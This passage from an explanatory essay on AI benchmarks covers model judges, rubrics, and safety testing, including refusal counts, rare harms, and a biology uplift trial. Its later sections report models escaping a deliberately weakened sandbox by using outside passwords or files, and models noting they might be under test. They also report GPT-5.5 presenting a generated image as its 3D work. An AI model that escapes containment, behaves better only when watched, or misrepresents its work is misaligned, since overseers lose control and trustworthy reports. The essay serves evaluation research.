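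| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 met almost the same share of the criteria, but Opus 5.5 is 189 points ahead, or odds of about three to one. Nearly all of that lead must come from the comparisons of analysis and presentation. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs less than Fable 5.2, leads the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*.

### Judges that polished work can fool

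These comparisons are only as reliable as the judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues documented several biases in language models used as judges. When they showed GPT-4 the same two answers in both orders, its verdict was consistent only 65 percent of the time, and when it was inconsistent it usually favoured the answer shown first. In 91 percent of cases, two weaker judges preferred an answer that had been padded with a reworded version of its own list. Those models are long out of date, and showing every pair in both orders largely cancels the order bias, but other biases are harder to remove.

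The Center for AI Safety built and tested a much more capable judge on RLI, an agent that opens the freelancer's files and the AI's in professional software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. People had accepted 3.3 percent of the work of four earlier models. The center adjusted the judge's threshold so that it accepted about the same share, then tested the judge on two newer models.

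| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

People must have rejected at least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted. They rejected 225 GPT-5.5 projects in total, so the judge accepted at least 12 percent of the unacceptable work. For the earlier models, that share was at most about 3 percent. The newer models' failures were evidently more convincing. A judge like this exaggerates progress because it makes more errors as the work becomes more polished.

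In the apartment project, for example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but it had used an image generator to make it. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A person who opens the 3D file sees this at once, but current agents are still clumsy with 3D software, so an agent judging the work has the same weakness as the agent that did it.

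The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, as easy-to-compute scores have often done in translation and coding. But it shrank Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 from five projects to two, so it is a poor way to separate models of similar ability.

### What a rubric cannot list

Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for RLI before choosing holistic judgement. They found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard, especially in design. For example, a hideous logo can meet a rubric that requires the company's name, two colours and a file that prints at any size. The rubric's writer could add "looks professional", but that item requires a holistic judgement, and markers will disagree about it as much as they would without a rubric. Rubric writers therefore have a reason to list what is easy to state, so even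 an expert's rubric can leave out qualities that matter.

APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, is also weighted toward tasks that are easy to score. Its rubrics list separate facts that a model can check, an approach Brand and Burnham consider reasonable. But about 90 percent of its tasks require a written reply instead of a file, though bankers and consultants spend much of their time on spreadsheets and slides.

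Rubrics are particularly bad at catching invented facts, because no one can list in advance every false statement a model might make. The current version of Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, partly solves this by having graders also compare each piece of work with the source documents. A significant invention, such as a fictitious court case, reduces the score to zero even if the work meets every criterion. The comparison does not catch other mistakes that the rubric leaves out, such as advice that is accurate but unwise.

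Automatic marking has also changed GDPval. The version that Artificial Analysis ran in early 2026 used a model to compare the work of different models and left out the human experts' work, so it could rank the models but not show how they compared with people. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes another version with a model judge, which drops seven of the 220 public tasks (3 percent) because they require judging videos or archive files. OpenAI had paid experts to do the marking so that it could include tasks that are hard for a program to mark.

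### Have better sources appeared?

Mercor recruits professionals to write tests and training material for AI developers. In October 2026 it published a map of 29 benchmarks against American occupations, and found that only 208 of 923 occupations, or 23 percent, had at least one task with five or more test items. This standard is very low, because five items give a sampling error of about 22 percentage points by the rule of thumb in the first section, and most occupations involve many different tasks.

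Mercor could sell the tests that its map shows are missing, which is a reason to check how it counted. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile by an investment-research firm, estimates that the company's revenue had reached a rate of $3 billion a year by the end of October, about four times the figure ten months earlier. The general finding is still believable, since the earlier study of 43 benchmarks also found large parts of the labour market neglected. Many of the uncovered occupations involve physical work, which a test on a computer could not cover.

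Mercor has also written an extended version of GDPval. Mercor reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 78.6 percent on the public tasks and 65.3 percent on the extended version. The other four leading models in its results scored 84 to 86 percent on the public tasks and 58 to 63 percent on the extended version, so Fable 5 moved from last of the five to first. Developers may have trained their models on work like the public tasks, or the new tasks may require different skills. Either way, a buyer who relied on the public scores could have picked the wrong model.

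These projects give considerable support to the hope that scarce data will lead people to better sources (see "Choosing development indicators when countries lack data"). Freelancers had kept records of real jobs for years, and Mazeika and colleagues bought 550 of them for an average of $41 each. The total was about $22,500, roughly one-sixth of what the final 240 projects had originally cost. A successor to HealthBench uses 525 real conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT. In each case, somebody willing to pay could get data that already existed or have experts produce them.

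Paying for the marking every year has been harder, as it was with household surveys. Scale Labs says that manual evaluation is too slow and expensive for testing new agents often. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI has an internal second version of GDPval with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. Because it is internal, outsiders can't repeat the results.

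Combining the two methods could reduce the time people spend reviewing. The centre's judge accepted 45 of Claude Opus 4.8's projects. Three people could review those 45 in about 26 hours of combined work and a random sample of 50 rejected projects in another 28, for a total of about 54 hours instead of 137. Their review would remove nearly all of the judge's false acceptances, and the random sample would show whether the judge was also rejecting much good work. This approach would save less time as models improved, because the judge would accept more projects and people would take longer to find faults in each one.

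## Safety tests and the behaviour they leave out

Developers also have to judge whether a model will do harm. Safety is an unusually broad concept, covering what a model writes to a suicidal teenager, whether it would help someone make a weapon, and what an agent does with a company's passwords during an overnight job. Public benchmarks for safety consist mostly of short questions because a program can mark the answers.

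### What a program can mark

Refusal is probably the easiest safety property to score. A tester sends a model a list of harmful requests and counts how many it declines, then does the same with harmless requests to see whether it declines too many. False statements are nearly as easy to score when the questions have known answers. TruthfulQA, for example, has 790 questions built around common misconceptions. Bias is also easy to score when the model must choose between fixed options, as in BBQ.

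Developers often score offensive language with Perspective API, an online service that rates how toxic a text is. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) notes that the API became the accepted standard despite known biases and will soon shut down. After that, new models will be hard to score on the same scale as old ones.

A count of blocked or refused requests doesn't show whether those decisions were right. In early testing, Anthropic's filters blocked about 55 percent fewer requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the count doesn't show whether the earlier blocks were mistakes or whether some were necessary.

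Effects on users are much harder to score, because a developer seldom learns what somebody did after reading a reply. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) that the model rarely refused harmless requests, but that some of its replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse. The company largely dealt with the worse replies by changing the standing instructions for its own chatbot.

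Testing an agent's behaviour over a long task requires a simulated workplace, often with another model playing the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. It also cites a benchmark in which agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline-booking tasks. A safety test that checks only for forbidden actions has the same weakness, since an agent that does nothing would get full marks.

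Rare harms are difficult for a different reason. If a model does something dangerous in a share *p* of conversations, a test of *n* conversations will catch it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations and a service handles ten million conversations a day. The service would produce about 100 cases daily, but a test of 1,000 conversations would have only a 1 percent chance of catching one. A 95 percent chance would require about 300,000 conversations. No panel of experts could read that many for each new model, so testers have to search for rare harms with a program, which works best for harms that somebody has already thought of.

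### 194,955 questions and five empty categories

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice sets out how. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared well-known benchmarks with the Code's list of 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and 9 propensities, such as discriminatory bias.

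Researchers reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies reported. They chose five of those benchmarks and added Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), for a total of 194,955 questions. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each question with every capability and propensity it seemed to test. Human experts had labelled 597 of the questions. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

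| Category | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Offensive hacking | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 | 0% |
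| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

To get the last column, Prandi and colleagues calculated the share of each benchmark's questions that carried a label, then averaged the six shares so that the largest benchmarks would not dominate. For hallucination, the shares range from 7 percent of BBQ to 93 percent of TruthfulQA. A question can carry several labels, so the averages for all 22 categories total about 136 percent, and the 61.6 and 31.2 percent overlap and should not be added.

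The judge also applied its labels loosely. It counted most of MMLU as a test of hallucination, since a model that gets an exam question wrong has stated something false. It labelled 1,852 of HLE's 2,500 questions as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, though HLE's questions cover topics like the anatomy of hummingbirds. Prandi and colleagues put the benchmarks' coverage of "harmful manipulation" at 88.2 percent, but only 642 of the questions counted in that figure tested the ability to manipulate or deceive. Nearly all the others were about hallucination or bias.

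The size of the collection is also misleading. MMLU has about 16,000 questions of its own, but the study counts 115,700. That is exactly the size of the full download, which includes 99,842 practice questions taken from other tests. More than half of the collection's 194,955 questions are therefore not used to calculate any model's MMLU score.

None of this changes the finding that some categories are empty. If such a generous judge found no question about evading oversight in the whole collection, it probably contains very few or none. The check against human labels cannot fully confirm this, because its 597 questions are unlikely to include any examples of something so rare.

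The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limitation. Five of the six were published by 2022, before agents were in wide use. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and a biology test from the research group SecureBio, though their survey showed that OpenAI and Anthropic used the biology test. Caban repeats their figures but applies the finding of no coverage to "the entire public benchmark corpus", which a study of six benchmarks cannot support.

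Benchmarks designed for safety also had gaps. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) compared three of them with 45 kinds of risk named in regulations and policies, and found that 21 appeared in one benchmark or none. Coverage has since improved. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) draws 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks to cover the Code's four main risks: manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The scores still depend on its authors' judgement of which benchmarks gave the clearest evidence for each risk.

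### What developers test in private

Developers also run tests that they do not publish in full. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that confidential tests are not part of any standard system of public accountability.

The private tests do cover some of the empty categories. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged the model's ability to automate AI research to be well below that of the company's own researchers. METR's outside tests were consistent with this. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations, not because of a benchmark score.

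Another test comes close to measuring whether a model evades oversight. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off. The models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping from it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's name for the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, which it offers to approved organisations. A program should be able to score such a test from a record of the files an agent opened, so some kinds of long-term conduct can be checked automatically once somebody has built the test environment.

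The improvement is hard to interpret, however. Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 remarked more often than Anthropic's other recent models that they might be taking a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent could have occurred because the model behaves better only when it suspects a test. Comparing the scenarios in which it voiced suspicion with the others would help to check this, though a model might suspect a test without mentioning it.

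It makes sense to keep such tests private, because developers could train on published escape scenarios and a detailed test of weapons knowledge might itself be dangerous. But outsiders then have to trust a summary by the company that wants to sell the model. Outside testers partly solve this problem. For example, METR and the UK AI Security Institute both examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release.

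### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Richard Ren and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that a public safety benchmark may mostly measure how capable a model is. They combined models' results on standard capability benchmarks into one score for general ability, then calculated how closely the ranking of models on each safety benchmark matched the ranking by that score.

Scores on TruthfulQA and on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with general ability. This is unsurprising, because a model that knows more will repeat fewer misconceptions and recognise more moral conventions. Scores on tests of bias and of resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) correlated much more weakly with ability. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models were generally less safe.

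The choice of metric could also decide the result. The Brier score is a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified. It averages (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the model's stated confidence and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent confidence, while another is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent. Both describe their own reliability perfectly, but their Brier scores differ:

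0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

The second model scores better only because it knows more. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score closely tracked general ability, while calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy, tracked it much less closely.

A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general ability. If a model gives fewer dangerous medical answers because it knows more medicine, patients are still safer. But Ren and colleagues objected that developers could present ordinary progress as the result of safety work, so they wanted safety researchers to concentrate on properties that do not improve automatically with ability.

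Desai and colleagues later found a link between BBQ accuracy and reasoning (see "Examination questions with one right answer"), which is less reassuring about bias tests. This does not necessarily contradict the 2024 result, because BBQ also produces a separate bias score. Safety benchmarks with the same label often give conflicting results, so removing the influence of general ability would not guarantee that the remaining differences in scores reflected a single property called safety.

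### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. A written test of whether the model knows the relevant biology is easy to run. The person would also have to do the laboratory work, and it is harder to test whether the model helps with that.

Models did extremely well on the written tests. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could use this knowledge. They gave 57 people written and computer-based biology problems, some with access to models and some with only the internet, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the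 internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, though the models often did better on their own.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested a similar question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks related to making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no scientific instruction. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

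The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed all three. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

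The result was so imprecise because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it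 deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

The ratios from the two studies are not directly comparable, because if 55.3 percent of people can grow cells without a model, even perfect success with one would give a ratio of only 1.8. But the models came from the same period, and the written results would have led most people to expect a larger laboratory effect than the trial found. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent success with models and 12 percent without.

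The written tests left out important things. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Forty percent of the people who had access to models never uploaded a picture for advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

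A written test can cost more to create than a trial costs to run. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped to run it. The same post gives about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. But a developer can rerun a written test on a new model almost at once, whereas repeating the trial would take another eight weeks and more than 20,000 hours of participants' time. This advantage shrinks if the written test becomes too easy for new models within months.

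The trial's results apply to the models of mid-2025 and quickly became outdated. Four new leading models appeared while it was running, and several generations have followed. People have also had more practice with AI, and developers have built more tools for biology. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from leading models. In one respect, the result might overstate the risk from public models, because participants used versions without the usual safety filters.

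Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The nearest recent evidence is an exercise in the Mythos 5.2 system card, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the participants' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No report has so far scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how original its ideas were. The estimates suggest that the model saves experts a good deal of time, but the graders were marking written reports, so the exercise again left out laboratory work.

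### Whether safety has a ground truth

Some problems with measuring safety would remain even if trials were better funded. Lotfi and colleagues, whose history of benchmarks is discussed in the section on translation, argue that safety differs in kind from capability. For most of its history, AI research asked whether machines could behave intelligently. That question has an answer that does not depend on who is judging, such as whether a program won a chess game. Researchers now also ask whether machines can be intelligent while remaining aligned with human wishes, interpretable and safe. People have to settle what those words require through deliberation, because the task does not determine the answer.

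Rising benchmark scores have generally accompanied real progress in capability, but Lotfi and colleagues say nobody has shown that this holds for safety. They therefore reject the idea that familiar benchmarks are the cautious choice for safety. Researchers who must raise a score to get published may abandon the exploratory work that could show what a good safety test would look like. Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks as one of several ways to judge research, and they also want long-term funding and places to publish work that no leaderboard can rank.

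Their contrast between capability and safety is too sharp in places. Capability often lacks a ready-made ground truth too. For example, the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of repairs that their own projects had merged. Some safety questions also have plain factual answers, such as whether an agent opened a file outside its sandbox.

The argument is stronger for decisions about how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, and Mowshowitz strongly disagrees. He cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, though that figure refers to a somewhat stronger internal model. A more precise estimate would narrow the dispute, but people would still have to decide how much acceleration is dangerous.

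### Narrow tests as alarms

A narrow test can be useful without measuring safety as a whole. A smoke alarm doesn't check a building's wiring or exits, but it is cheap, it works the same way every time, and people know what to do when it goes off. A safety benchmark can be similarly useful if developers run it after every change to a model.

Suppose a hypothetical model refuses 99 percent of a set of harmful requests, and an update lowers this to 97 percent. On 1,000 requests, failures rise from about 10 to 30. The sampling error on that difference is about √(10 + 30), or 6, so the increase of 20 is very unlikely to be chance. Experts reading 50 replies would find an average of 0.5 failures before the update and 1.5 after it, so they would probably miss the change. A large, easily scored test is therefore better than expert review of a small sample for catching a known problem that has returned.

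An alarm also needs a threshold that people have agreed on beforehand, because a company that sets it after seeing the score can always find reasons to set it a little higher. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic did not make clear what result in the biology exercise would have crossed the threshold. The threshold should come from the kind of deliberation Lotfi and colleagues discuss, since a program can only check whether a score exceeds it.

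Written biology tests used to work well as warnings of risk, because a model that scored below experts was unlikely to help a novice much. METR's post argues that now that models outscore experts, most of these tests can no longer rule out a risk on their own. It proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, with written benchmarks for each new model in between. The trials would cost about $3.8 million a year at the price of the first one. They would show how far to trust the benchmark scores, which would give an early sign if a new model were very different from those in the last trial.

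The proposal depends on the company being able to correct mistakes after release. If a trial showed that a model was more dangerous than its benchmark results had suggested, the company could tighten the safeguards on its own servers. It could not do so for a model whose weights people had already downloaded, so by METR's argument it would need stronger evidence before releasing the weights.
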